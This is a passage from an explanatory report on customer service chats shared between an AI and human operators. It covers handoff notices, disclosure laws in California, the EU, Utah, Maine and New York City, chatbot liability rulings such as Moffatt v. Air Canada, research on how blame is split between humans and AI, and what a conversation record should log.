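| When Maria accepts, before message 4 | "Maria, an employee, has joined and is now answering you." |
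| Message 4 | Sender: "Maria, employee". On tapping: "AI wrote this. Maria sent it unchanged." |
| Message 5 | Sender: "Maria, employee". On tapping: "AI drafted this. Maria set the refund at €54." |
| Message 6 | Sender: "Maria, employee". On tapping: "Maria wrote this." |
| After message 6 | "Maria has left the chat. The AI assistant is answering again. To ask for an employee, type 'employee'." |
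| Message 8 | Sender: "AI assistant". "Maria approved your €54 refund. Our payment system shows that it will arrive on Friday." |

A customer who is halfway through typing a question when Maria leaves may still send it without noticing the handback notice. Google's format told companies when a customer was typing, and software can use such a signal to delay the handback until the message arrives. Maria can then answer it herself or leave it to the AI. Message 8 names Maria as the person who approved the refund, and the AI gives the date only after checking the payment system.

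Customers who tap on message 4 will learn that the apology came from an AI, and some will think less of it. Maria could avoid this by writing two sentences of her own. That may be a better use of her time than rewording a routine explanation.

Evidence supports some of these choices. The telecommunications study supports a notice when the operator joins, because the upfront notice alone left people unsure. The EU's user tests support words instead of bare icons, and the studies of wording support avoiding "AI-generated" for a message in which a human made the key decision. The evidence for showing details on demand is weaker, since it comes mostly from interviews with 40 news readers. Customers who never tap for details will learn only that employees sometimes use AI.

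The handback notice is based on judgement, because customers in these experiments were never told that a human had left. The choice of "sent" over "reviewed" and the separate mention of who set the refund are also based on judgement. A company could test the handback notice by showing it in a random half of handbacks and asking customers, after their next message, who they thought would read that message.

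## What does the law require people to be told?

Most of the new laws on customer service AI require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The laws cover much less of what happens later in a conversation, when a human sends a reply the AI drafted, takes over, or hands control back.

### California's AB 1609

A 2018 California law bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). A chatbot that answers a question about a customer's bill usually isn't used for either purpose.

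AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, became law on 28 September 2026 and applies whether or not a company intends to deceive anyone. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California.

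These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as a human. They must also clearly disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled" into thinking it is human. The June version of the bill had "would be misled", so the final wording probably requires disclosure in more cases. The notice must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so on a phone line it must be spoken. A company of this size probably couldn't call its AI "Sam" and not tell customers it was an AI, as Cursor did.

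The law also requires businesses to let customers ask for a human during business hours with an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them to an employee within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment no more than one business day later. Once an employee has joined, the business must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute deadline for a first response doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

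A business can show good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply with the law. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether keeping 100 customers waiting counts as one violation or 100. If each customer counted separately, the maximum penalty would be $5,000 + 99 × $10,000 = $995,000.

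Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, including appointments and billing. Credit reporting agencies and lines reserved for employees or other businesses are also exempt. The law excuses companies that can't comply because of an emergency or something else they couldn't foresee or control.

AB 1609 exempts phone and water services that are subject to certain state utility rules and comply with them. The law might therefore not apply to a phone company like the one in the phone bill example, even if its revenue is far above the threshold.

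### From five minutes to fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced AB 1609 in January 2026. The original version gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a human, according to his office's press release, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*. Legislators weakened most of the bill's requirements over the following months. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of business groups, describes the March version in detail.

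| | March 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a human | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | One hour |
| Strength of the time limits | Fixed | Good-faith effort |
| Phone line | Required | Not required if the company has none and offers another prompt route to a human |
| AI disclosure | Readily accessible throughout the conversation | Clear and conspicuous, with no rule on how long it lasts |
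| Penalty | Up to $10,000, for a pattern or practice of violations | Up to $5,000, then $10,000, with no pattern needed |

The penalty is the exception, because prosecutors no longer have to show a pattern of violations. For mixed conversations, the most important loss is the duty to keep the disclosure accessible throughout, which would have let customers check who was speaking after a handback. The Chamber of Commerce had called that duty unclear, especially for phone calls.

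District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer service workers, sponsored the bill. In *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the union's argument that customers get stuck in repetitive loops and that AI threatens to displace workers. The committee also cites an Ipsos paper in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively and 88% preferred talking to a human.

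The Ipsos paper dates from 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since then. A preference for humans also doesn't show that humans solve more problems. The Taobao experiment offers better support for the sponsor, because workers could repair chats the AI couldn't resolve, but they had less success once customers were frustrated. A customer who can ask for a human at any point may get one before becoming frustrated.

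The Chamber of Commerce argued that strict time limits would make employees rush. Its example was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. An employee who rushes the checks on the death, the caller's identity and their legal authority might let a fraudster through. This objection is much weaker against the final law, which has longer limits and requires only a good-faith effort. The coalition had also asked for flexibility over callbacks, which the appointment option provides.

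The law requires a large business to provide access to a human whether or not it has a chatbot, and the law's definition of services leaves out those with a free option. InternetWorks, an industry group that opposed the bill, had argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all of them, including users of free services, but that doesn't fit the final text well.

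The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) pointed out that the bill didn't require companies to record their response times, so prosecutors would have to rely on customers' complaints to prove that a company was too slow. The final law doesn't require this either. The foundation preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved. That is closer to what customers want, but someone would have to judge whether each problem had been solved, which is harder than measuring response times.

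### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious or a narrow exception for law enforcement applies. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

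A company that buys its AI from a vendor may therefore depend on the vendor to build in the notice. That could cause problems when a human operator hands the conversation back to the AI, because the vendor designs the notice, but the company often decides when the handback happens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply Article 50. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They only briefly address conversations that combine AI and human messages.

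Under the guidelines, a company can skip the notice on the grounds that the use of AI is obvious only when there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. The Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that don't qualify, because users may mistake their replies for a human's. Users have even more reason for doubt in a mixed conversation, where a human writes some of the replies.

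Under the guidelines, Article 50(1) doesn't apply when customer service staff use AI tools to help them communicate, because the customer isn't interacting directly with the AI. But it still applies when the AI itself messages the customer, even if a human could step in or review the messages. An arrangement like Taobao's, in which the AI writes to the customer while a worker watches, would therefore need a notice in the EU.

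If a service mixes AI and human messages, the company must disclose which messages the AI generated. It does not have to disclose AI messages that humans have "properly reviewed and sent" as the "main interlocutors", meaning the customer's main conversation partners.

The guidelines don't define a proper review of a chat message, so it is unclear how an operator would meet this test. An operator who spends seven seconds on a draft and sends it with one click has reviewed it in some sense, but a regulator might not consider that review proper.

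The meaning of "main interlocutor" is also unsettled. In the phone bill example, Maria is clearly the customer's main conversation partner while she is answering, and she sends three of the company's five messages. But in the telecommunications company's chats, employees sent only about one message in seven. If a regulator looked at the whole chat, the AI would be the main conversation partner, and an AI reply that an employee had only confirmed might need a label.

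### What the EU guidelines say about handoffs

According to the guidelines, a single prominent notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases. The notice has to be specific, so a general statement that a website's services use AI is not enough. The word "assistant" by itself is also not enough, because a human can be an assistant too.

The European Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as health advice, financial advice and complaint handling. For phone calls, it suggests spoken reminders after an interruption or when the AI's role changes. This suggestion comes closest to describing a handback, but the Commission lists it as one possible technique, not as a separate duty.

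A stronger passage directs providers to ensure disclosure when someone asks about the AI's nature, or when the exchange suggests they are probably confused about it. If the customer in message 7 writes "Thanks, Maria, can you confirm the date?" after Maria has left, the confusion is plain and the AI should correct it. If the customer only asks "Will it definitely arrive on Friday?", the message doesn't show who they think is reading it. A cautious company would still give a notice, because the customer was talking to a human a moment earlier and the conversation is about a complaint.

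Neither Article 50 nor the guidelines require a notice that a human has joined. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content doesn't require one either, because it doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* leaves companies to choose how to meet that duty, taking the guidelines into account.

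### Why the exemption for reviewed text doesn't apply to chats

Article 50(4) requires labels on AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's summary of a town council decision. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption applies only to that labelling rule, so it doesn't cover every AI draft an operator approves.

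Private correspondence, including professional correspondence, doesn't count as published under the guidelines. A message about one customer's refund therefore needs no label under Article 50(4), whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Operators' drafts don't require disclosure either, but that is because the customer is dealing directly with a human.

The standard for published text may still indicate what regulators will expect of a proper review. The reviewer must examine the substance and check the facts, so a quick approval or a spelling check isn't enough. If regulators applied this standard to chats, an operator who approved the €18 refund without opening the account would not meet it. This is an inference from a related rule, as the guidelines don't connect the two.

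Article 50(2) also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The rule covers text that combines AI and human writing, so it appears to apply to drafting software even when the customer doesn't need a visible notice. A two-line chat reply is difficult to mark, for the reasons discussed earlier with watermarks and content credentials.

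### Messages to patients

California has a separate law for AI messages in health care, AB 3030, which has been in force since January 2025. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer saying that AI generated it, and must explain how to contact a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat, and the patient must hear it at the start and end of a phone call.

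None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A nurse who reviews an AI draft about a test result can therefore send it without mentioning AI, but a receptionist who checks it just as carefully can't. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the review, so the doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation would probably still have met the exemption.

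AB 3030 doesn't cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills, and AB 1609 exempts hospitals' communications about them. As written, neither law would require a hospital's AI to identify itself when discussing a patient's bill. California's older bot law would still apply if the hospital used the AI to deceive the patient into a purchase.

### Utah, Maine and New York City

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, generally requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with an AI. Doctors and others in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, for example when the AI collects health information and gives medical advice. The Act defines generative AI as working with limited or no human oversight, which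 suggests that the Act doesn't cover AI drafts that an operator checks.

Disclosure on request doesn't help a customer who believes Maria is still answering after a handback, because that customer has no reason to ask. In 2025 California considered a bill, AB 410, that would have required bots to answer truthfully when asked and to identify themselves before any interaction. The bill stalled in a Senate committee.

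Maine's law, passed in 2025, is closer to AB 1609. It bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing the chatbot is human, unless the business gives a clear notice. Unlike AB 1609, it has no revenue threshold.

New York City proposed rules for automated customer service in October 2026. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, the rules would make it a deceptive trade practice to use a chatbot or phone menu without clearly telling consumers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human. Gold (2026) reports in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that businesses would also have to connect people to a human quickly if the chatbot couldn't help.

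New York City's proposed rules would apply to any company doing business in the city (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The penalties would be smaller than California's, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The city scheduled a hearing for 19 November and planned a transition period before companies had to comply. It called the proposal the first of its kind in the country, although AB 1609 had become law three weeks earlier.

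*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, from a consultant's blog called Chatbots Behaving Badly, says the proposal would presume that a company was acting deceptively if it offered no way out of its automated system, unless the company could show otherwise. In *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026), the lawyer Alexei Klestoff says he expects companies to keep automating under laws like these but to save less money from it.

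The main uncertainty is which systems used in mixed conversations the city's rules would cover. Sundaram reports that the rules apply where technology makes all or "substantially all" of the communication. California's 2018 law uses the same phrase to define a bot. The telecommunications company's chatbot sent about 86% of the company's messages, and the city or a court would have to decide whether that is "substantially all". If it isn't, a company could avoid the rules by having employees confirm an occasional reply.

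### Four moments in a conversation

The table compares what each law requires a company to tell the customer. "Reading" marks an interpretation of the law's wording that isn't a court ruling, and "guidelines" marks the European Commission's non-binding view. The New York City entries are based on published accounts of the proposal.

| Law | The AI speaks alone | A human sends an AI draft | A human takes over | The AI returns |
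|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Reading: no notice, because the customer is dealing with an employee | Empty | Reading: disclose again if the customer is likely to think the employee is still there |
| EU, Article 50(1) | Disclose the AI unless it is obvious | Guidelines: no notice if the human is the main conversation partner and properly reviewed the draft | Empty | Guidelines: disclose again if the customer seems confused; reminders likely for complaints |
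| California, AB 3030 (health messages) | Disclaimer and a way to contact a human | No disclaimer if a licensed provider read and reviewed it | Empty | Reading: the disclaimer must be on display again |
| Utah | Disclose if asked; without being asked in some high-risk uses | Reading: no notice if a human really oversees the draft | Empty | Reading: same as when the AI speaks alone |
| Maine | Clear notice if a reasonable consumer could be misled | Reading: probably no notice, but the text doesn't mention drafts | Empty | Reading: notice if the consumer could think a human is still answering |
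| New York City (proposed) | Notice at the start | Reading: may fall outside the rules if humans send enough of the messages | Empty | Empty |

Every cell for a human takeover is empty because these laws were written to stop companies from passing off an AI as a human, not the reverse. AB 1609 can require a company to bring in an employee within 15 minutes, but it doesn't require the company to tell the customer when the employee takes over. Customers in the telecommunications study wrote differently once they knew a human might read their messages, and a customer might tell a machine something private that they wouldn't want an employee to see. Legislators may have left out a notice requirement because they assumed that nobody minds getting a human instead of a machine.

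AB 1609 and Maine's law provide the strongest case for a notice when the AI returns, because neither ties disclosure to the start of the conversation. Under both, disclosure depends on whether the customer is likely to be misled, and that risk is high just after a human has left. If the software kept Maria's name on message 8, a company covered by AB 1609 would arguably also break the ban on presenting a chatbot as human.

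The phone company in the example charges in euros, so suppose it operates in the EU. It must tell the customer that they are talking to an AI by the AI's first reply, in message 2, and should tell them again when Maria hands the conversation back to the AI. It doesn't have to announce Maria's arrival. It also doesn't have to reveal that AI drafted her apology, if she properly reviewed it and counts as the customer's main conversation partner.

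## Who answers for a message that both produced?

A company can give every notice the law requires and still send a customer the wrong answer. Suppose Maria had missed the mistake in message 5 and refunded €18 instead of €54. The company would still be legally liable for the remaining €36. Whether Maria is morally to blame depends on what she could have known and done. Someone at the company would also have to explain and correct the error, though not necessarily the person who caused it.

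### Who is liable to the customer?

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada didn't pay.

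The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page, because a customer had no reason to trust one more than the other. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost, plus interest and fees.

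The ruling rested on negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A company that had taken reasonable care might therefore have a defence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the ruling leaves open how much testing would be enough to show reasonable care. The ruling also comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts.

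German courts reached similar conclusions in 2026. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in May against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery". The clinic argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements, according to the law firm CMS. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and held the two doctors responsible for its statements, whatever data had gone into it. A consumer organisation brought the case under unfair competition law and sought an injunction rather than compensation. The judgment was not yet final in June.

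That month, another German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). The security association ASIS International reports that a disclaimer telling users to check didn't protect Google either, and that Google planned to appeal.

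In all three cases, software gave people its answers directly, whereas an operator approves an AI draft before it goes out. That approval is unlikely to help the company, because employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, a rule called vicarious liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pennsylvania, where a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares and treated the employer as 64% at fault. On this approach, a phone company that blamed Maria would still be responsible for her share of the fault.

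### When the nearest human takes the blame

A company can pay the customer and still blame its operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the human's expense. It can arise by accident or on purpose, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

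One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the summary in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), the operators got almost all the blame, even though the plant had known problems with its filters and the control room didn't properly show them what was happening.

An operator who approves AI drafts is in a similar position. The company chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides how many chats each operator handles, but the customer sees Maria's name on the message. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a related worry in medicine, where the clinician nearest to the AI may become a "liability sink". Clinicians are often the easiest people to sue, even when others are more at fault. Maria is less likely to face a lawsuit over a phone bill, but she could still lose a bonus or her job.

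### Do people really blame the human more?

Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested the pattern with 786 people. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One drove, and the other was supposed to watch and step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

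When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, the main driver by failing to swerve and the backup by failing to intervene, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility, on a 100-point scale. They also blamed a machine main driver less for the same mistake when its backup was a human (57.2) than when its backup was a machine (68.0).

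An uncorrected AI draft resembles the crash in which both drivers fail, because the AI makes a mistake and the operator, whose job is to catch it, doesn't. The effect appeared in all five of Awad and colleagues' studies, but its size is uncertain. In the largest study, with 2,000 people, the gap was only 2.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

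Office work offers a closer comparison. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. The scenarios described a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, without revealing which member had caused the error. When participants divided responsibility between the two, they gave the human 7 to 14 points more out of 100 if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person. They did this even when they had to imagine being the human.

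The researchers think people hold the AI less responsible because they see it as less free to choose. In one study, this perception accounted for 5.33 points of the 12.15-point effect, or a little under half.

Hohenstein and Jung found the opposite in an experiment where students chatted with a partner and tried to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and refused to agree in half the chats. Some students used an ordinary messaging app, while others used one that offered AI-written replies. After failed chats, students gave the partner 83.5% of the responsibility with the ordinary app but only 64.0% with the AI app. The AI had become the crumple zone and absorbed some of the blame, although the partner never used its suggestions.

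Part of this difference may come from the questionnaire. Students with the ordinary app could divide responsibility only between themselves and their partner, while those with the AI app could also assign some to the AI. They assigned the AI about 16% on average, and some may have done so only because it was listed. Each of these two groups had only 24 students.

The human's job may also explain why the results differ. The partner in the lifeboat task had no duty to check an AI's work, but the backup driver did, and so does an operator who reviews drafts, so Maria should expect people to treat her more like the backup driver. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same wrong refund and varying only whether they learn that an AI drafted it.

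Customers can end up with some of the blame too. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harm involving AI, and 36% assigned some to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and had them divide the fault again. In 73% of the cases where the AI had received fault, at least some of that fault went to the victim or the AI's user instead of the company that deployed it.

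This figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone else's share. On a stricter measure that allows for this, blame shifted towards the victim or user in 27% of cases. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI removed, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. A phone customer could likewise be blamed for not noticing that €18 covered only one month.

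### Does pressing send make someone responsible?

The argument for holding operators responsible is that they can reject any draft. A manager who signs a letter likewise answers for it, even if an assistant wrote it. If operators weren't responsible for what they send, the company would have little reason to make them review drafts.

However, people often put their names to AI text that they don't regard as their own. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people publish postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one postcard and got the others from GPT-3, an early language model. Participants tended to feel that the AI's postcards belonged to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field. Letting people edit up to 30 words made them feel more in control of a postcard, but didn't clearly make them feel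 that it was theirs.

Whether people credit an AI depends partly on the form they fill in. In a second study with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues replaced the blank author field with a list of options that included the AI, and 71 participants credited it. Slightly more, 79, credited a supposed human ghostwriter. The messages were postcards rather than promises of money, but the results suggest that Maria's name on a message doesn't show that she thinks of it as hers.

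Her feelings don't settle whether she is responsible, since people can be responsible for things they would rather disown. Philosophers usually require that a person helped to cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough, as Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, explain. For an operator who sends an AI draft, these requirements lead to four practical conditions:

- **Knowledge:** the operator can see the facts needed to spot the error.
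- **Time:** the operator has long enough to check them.
- **Authority:** the operator can change both the wording and the decision behind it.
- **Freedom from pressure:** the operator doesn't suffer for rejecting a draft.

Faas and colleagues tested how much choice people need in order to feel responsible. They had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with software that left six, four, two or one of six actions available. Participants with one action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more. They also felt that they understood less and had less influence on the outcome. Having six actions instead of two made no clear difference, so even a small choice seemed to be enough.

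All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice. A "discard" button is also a pseudo-choice if an operator has no time to write a different reply. The study measured how responsible people felt, but an operator could feel blameless after ignoring an obvious mistake.

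### Maria's messages

Message 4, the apology, meets the conditions easily. Maria has read the complaint, and checking a 30-word draft takes less than ten seconds. If the AI had added "You can keep the discount until December", she would be responsible for letting that promise through.

The refund in message 5 is different because Maria can't check the amount just by reading the draft. If she had sent €18, her share of the blame would depend on her working conditions:

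| Condition | Maria is fairly responsible | The company is mostly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | All three bills are open beside the draft | She sees only the latest bill |
| Time | She has several minutes | Three other customers are waiting |
| Authority | She can change the refund herself | A manager must approve any change |
| Freedom from pressure | Her managers reward careful corrections | Her pay depends on how many chats she closes |

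Real workplaces can fall well short of the middle column, as Taobao's seven-second checks did. Even in such a workplace, if Maria knows she can't check refunds properly and never tells anyone, she shares responsibility for the errors that follow. In the original example she caught the mistake, and she deserves credit under the same conditions that could make her blameworthy.

Suppose that in message 8 the AI denies the refund the operator promised. She neither wrote nor sent that message. If she has closed the chat, she can't prevent the denial. If she is still supervising, she can prevent it only if she sees the message, or an alarm, in time to step in. She might also share the blame if the software prompted her to record the refund before the handback and she didn't. If the software gave her no way to record it, the fault lies with whoever designed the handback.

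The contradiction doesn't free the company from Maria's promise. Air Canada's chatbot and website also disagreed, and the tribunal didn't expect the customer, Moffatt, to work out which was right. But Moffatt had bought flights because of the chatbot's answer, and a claim for negligent misrepresentation covers losses of that kind. A phone customer who hadn't spent anything because of Maria's promise would need another argument, such as that the company had overcharged them or that her promise was binding.

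*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, a rule that could make the promise binding. The rule requires a business to keep an agent's promise if the business led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to make it. The rule easily applies to Maria, because the company put her in the chat to settle complaints.

An AI that promises too much is a harder case. The article cites a February 2026 post on a British legal advice forum about a customer who placed an order worth over £8,000 after a chatbot offered them 80% off. The customer's claim would be weaker if they must have realised the offer was a mistake.

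### If everyone shares responsibility, does anyone have it?

Judging operators by their working conditions could give everyone an excuse. Maria can blame her workload, her manager can reply that she was free to reject the draft, and the vendor can argue that its AI only made a suggestion. Nyilasy and colleagues describe two versions of the problem. In a "responsibility gap", the AI is so opaque that blaming anyone seems impossible, while in "responsibility abundance", so many people could be responsible that it is unclear who is. A rule that the sender always answers for the message would avoid both.

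But that rule would also give managers less reason to improve the drafts or reduce the workload, since Maria would always take the blame. Blaming her manager doesn't have to make her less responsible. In the driving experiment, participants rated the human and the machine separately, and the two ratings added up to well over 100. Maria can deserve serious blame for not reading a draft, and her manager can deserve just as much for giving her seven seconds to do it. The experiments with sliders and percentages couldn't show this, because participants could only assign more responsibility to one party by taking it from another.

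Shares of compensation do have to add up to the total loss. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making companies and users who are careless with generative AI jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can collect the full compensation from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a customer loses €1,000, and a court finds the phone company 40% at fault, its AI vendor 50% and the customer 10%. If each party paid only its own share and the vendor were bankrupt, the customer would get €400. With joint and several liability, the customer could collect €900 from the phone company, which would then have to try to recover €500 from the vendor.

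One objection is that a company could pay for mistakes that were mostly someone else's. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides fault for discrimination by automated decision systems between developers and deployers, according to how much each contributed. In the mock jury experiment, telling people about rules like joint and several liability rarely changed how they assigned fault, so the proposal probably wouldn't lead jurors to distort their findings.

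A company shouldn't have to settle who was at fault before it corrects an error. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update could help future customers, but Moffatt had to wait another year for an order requiring the airline to pay.

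A company can avoid this by assigning the work in advance. Whoever is responsible for the customer's next reply could fix that customer's problem, while a named manager answers for the AI's instructions and looks for other customers who got the same wrong answer. Faas and colleagues also recommend telling people who oversee an AI where their own responsibility ends, so that they don't become scapegoats. If Maria had sent €18, the next operator could pay the missing €36 immediately, and the manager would check whether the AI had been drafting one-month refunds for everyone.

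## What should the record of the conversation show?

How much blame Maria deserves for a wrong refund depends partly on what was on her screen and how long she had to look at it. An ordinary transcript records neither, only the messages each side sent, usually with a name and a time. Message 5 would appear simply as Maria's offer of €54. Nobody reading it later could tell that the AI drafted the message, that the draft offered €18, or that Maria had it open for a minute and a half.

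A transcript also leaves out who was in control while nobody was writing. If the customer waited three minutes for message 4, Maria may have been reading the complaint, or the chat may have been in a queue.

Asking Maria afterwards is a poor substitute for a record. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) notes that people misremember whether words and ideas came from them or from an AI, especially when both contributed. The paper presents a tool for tracking AI edits to a text, which saves each request to the AI as it happens, with its purpose, the passage it concerns, and the text before and after.

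### The recorder in an automated car

After a crash involving an automated car, investigators need to know whether the driver or the software was in control. UN Regulation 157, which sets the 10-second takeover rule described earlier, therefore requires a data recorder. In the text published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), each entry must include the event, any reason for it, the date, and the time to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. If two events have the same time, their order must still be clear.

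Most of the events have a counterpart in a conversation:

| Event in the car | Reasons the recorder distinguishes | Counterpart in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The system switches on | None | The AI starts answering, or an operator hands the conversation back |
| The system switches off | The driver used the off switch, steered, braked or accelerated | An operator takes over, by pressing the button or just by typing |
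| The system asks the driver to take over | Planned event, unplanned event, absent or unavailable driver, system failure and others | An escalation, caused by a customer's request, an alarm, a company rule or a fault |
| The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input | None | The software blocks an operator's message |
| The system starts an emergency stop | None | No operator accepts, so the AI books a callback and stops |

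The reason for each takeover is worth storing because takeovers can turn out differently depending on their cause. On Taobao, takeovers after technical problems went much better than those after signs of frustration. A company that logged only the time of each takeover couldn't have found this difference.

The record of a conversation needs to show when an AI draft appeared, what the operator changed, when the message went out and which notices the customer saw. A car's record doesn't need these extra entries because the driver doesn't approve each turn of the wheel before the software makes it.

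Regulation 157 also requires a working recorder before the automated driving system can switch on. If the recorder fails during a journey, the car normally has to prompt the driver to take over. A company could likewise stop its AI from answering when logging fails and let operators reply without it.

### The record for messages 2 to 8

The phone company's record might look like this, with invented times and shortened messages:

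| Message | Time | In control | Drafter | AI version | Draft text | Sent text | Approver | Notice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14:02:05 | AI | AI | 7.2 | "Your discount ended." | Same | None | "AI assistant" |
| 3 | 14:03:20 | AI | Customer | None | None | "You promised it until December." | None | Afterwards: "We're finding an employee" |
| 4 | 14:06:40 | Maria | AI | 7.2 | "We're sorry for the trouble." | Same | Maria | "Maria, an employee, has joined" |
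| 5 | 14:08:15 | Maria | AI, then Maria | 7.2 | "We'll refund €18." | "We'll refund €54." | Maria | "Maria, employee" |
| 6 | 14:08:50 | Maria | Maria | None | None | "The money will arrive by Friday." | Maria | "Maria, employee" |
| 7 | 14:10:30 | AI | Customer | None | None | "Will it arrive on Friday?" | None | At 14:09:30: "Maria has left the chat" |
| 8 | 14:10:36 | AI | AI | 7.2 | "Our payment system shows Friday." | Same | None | "AI assistant" |

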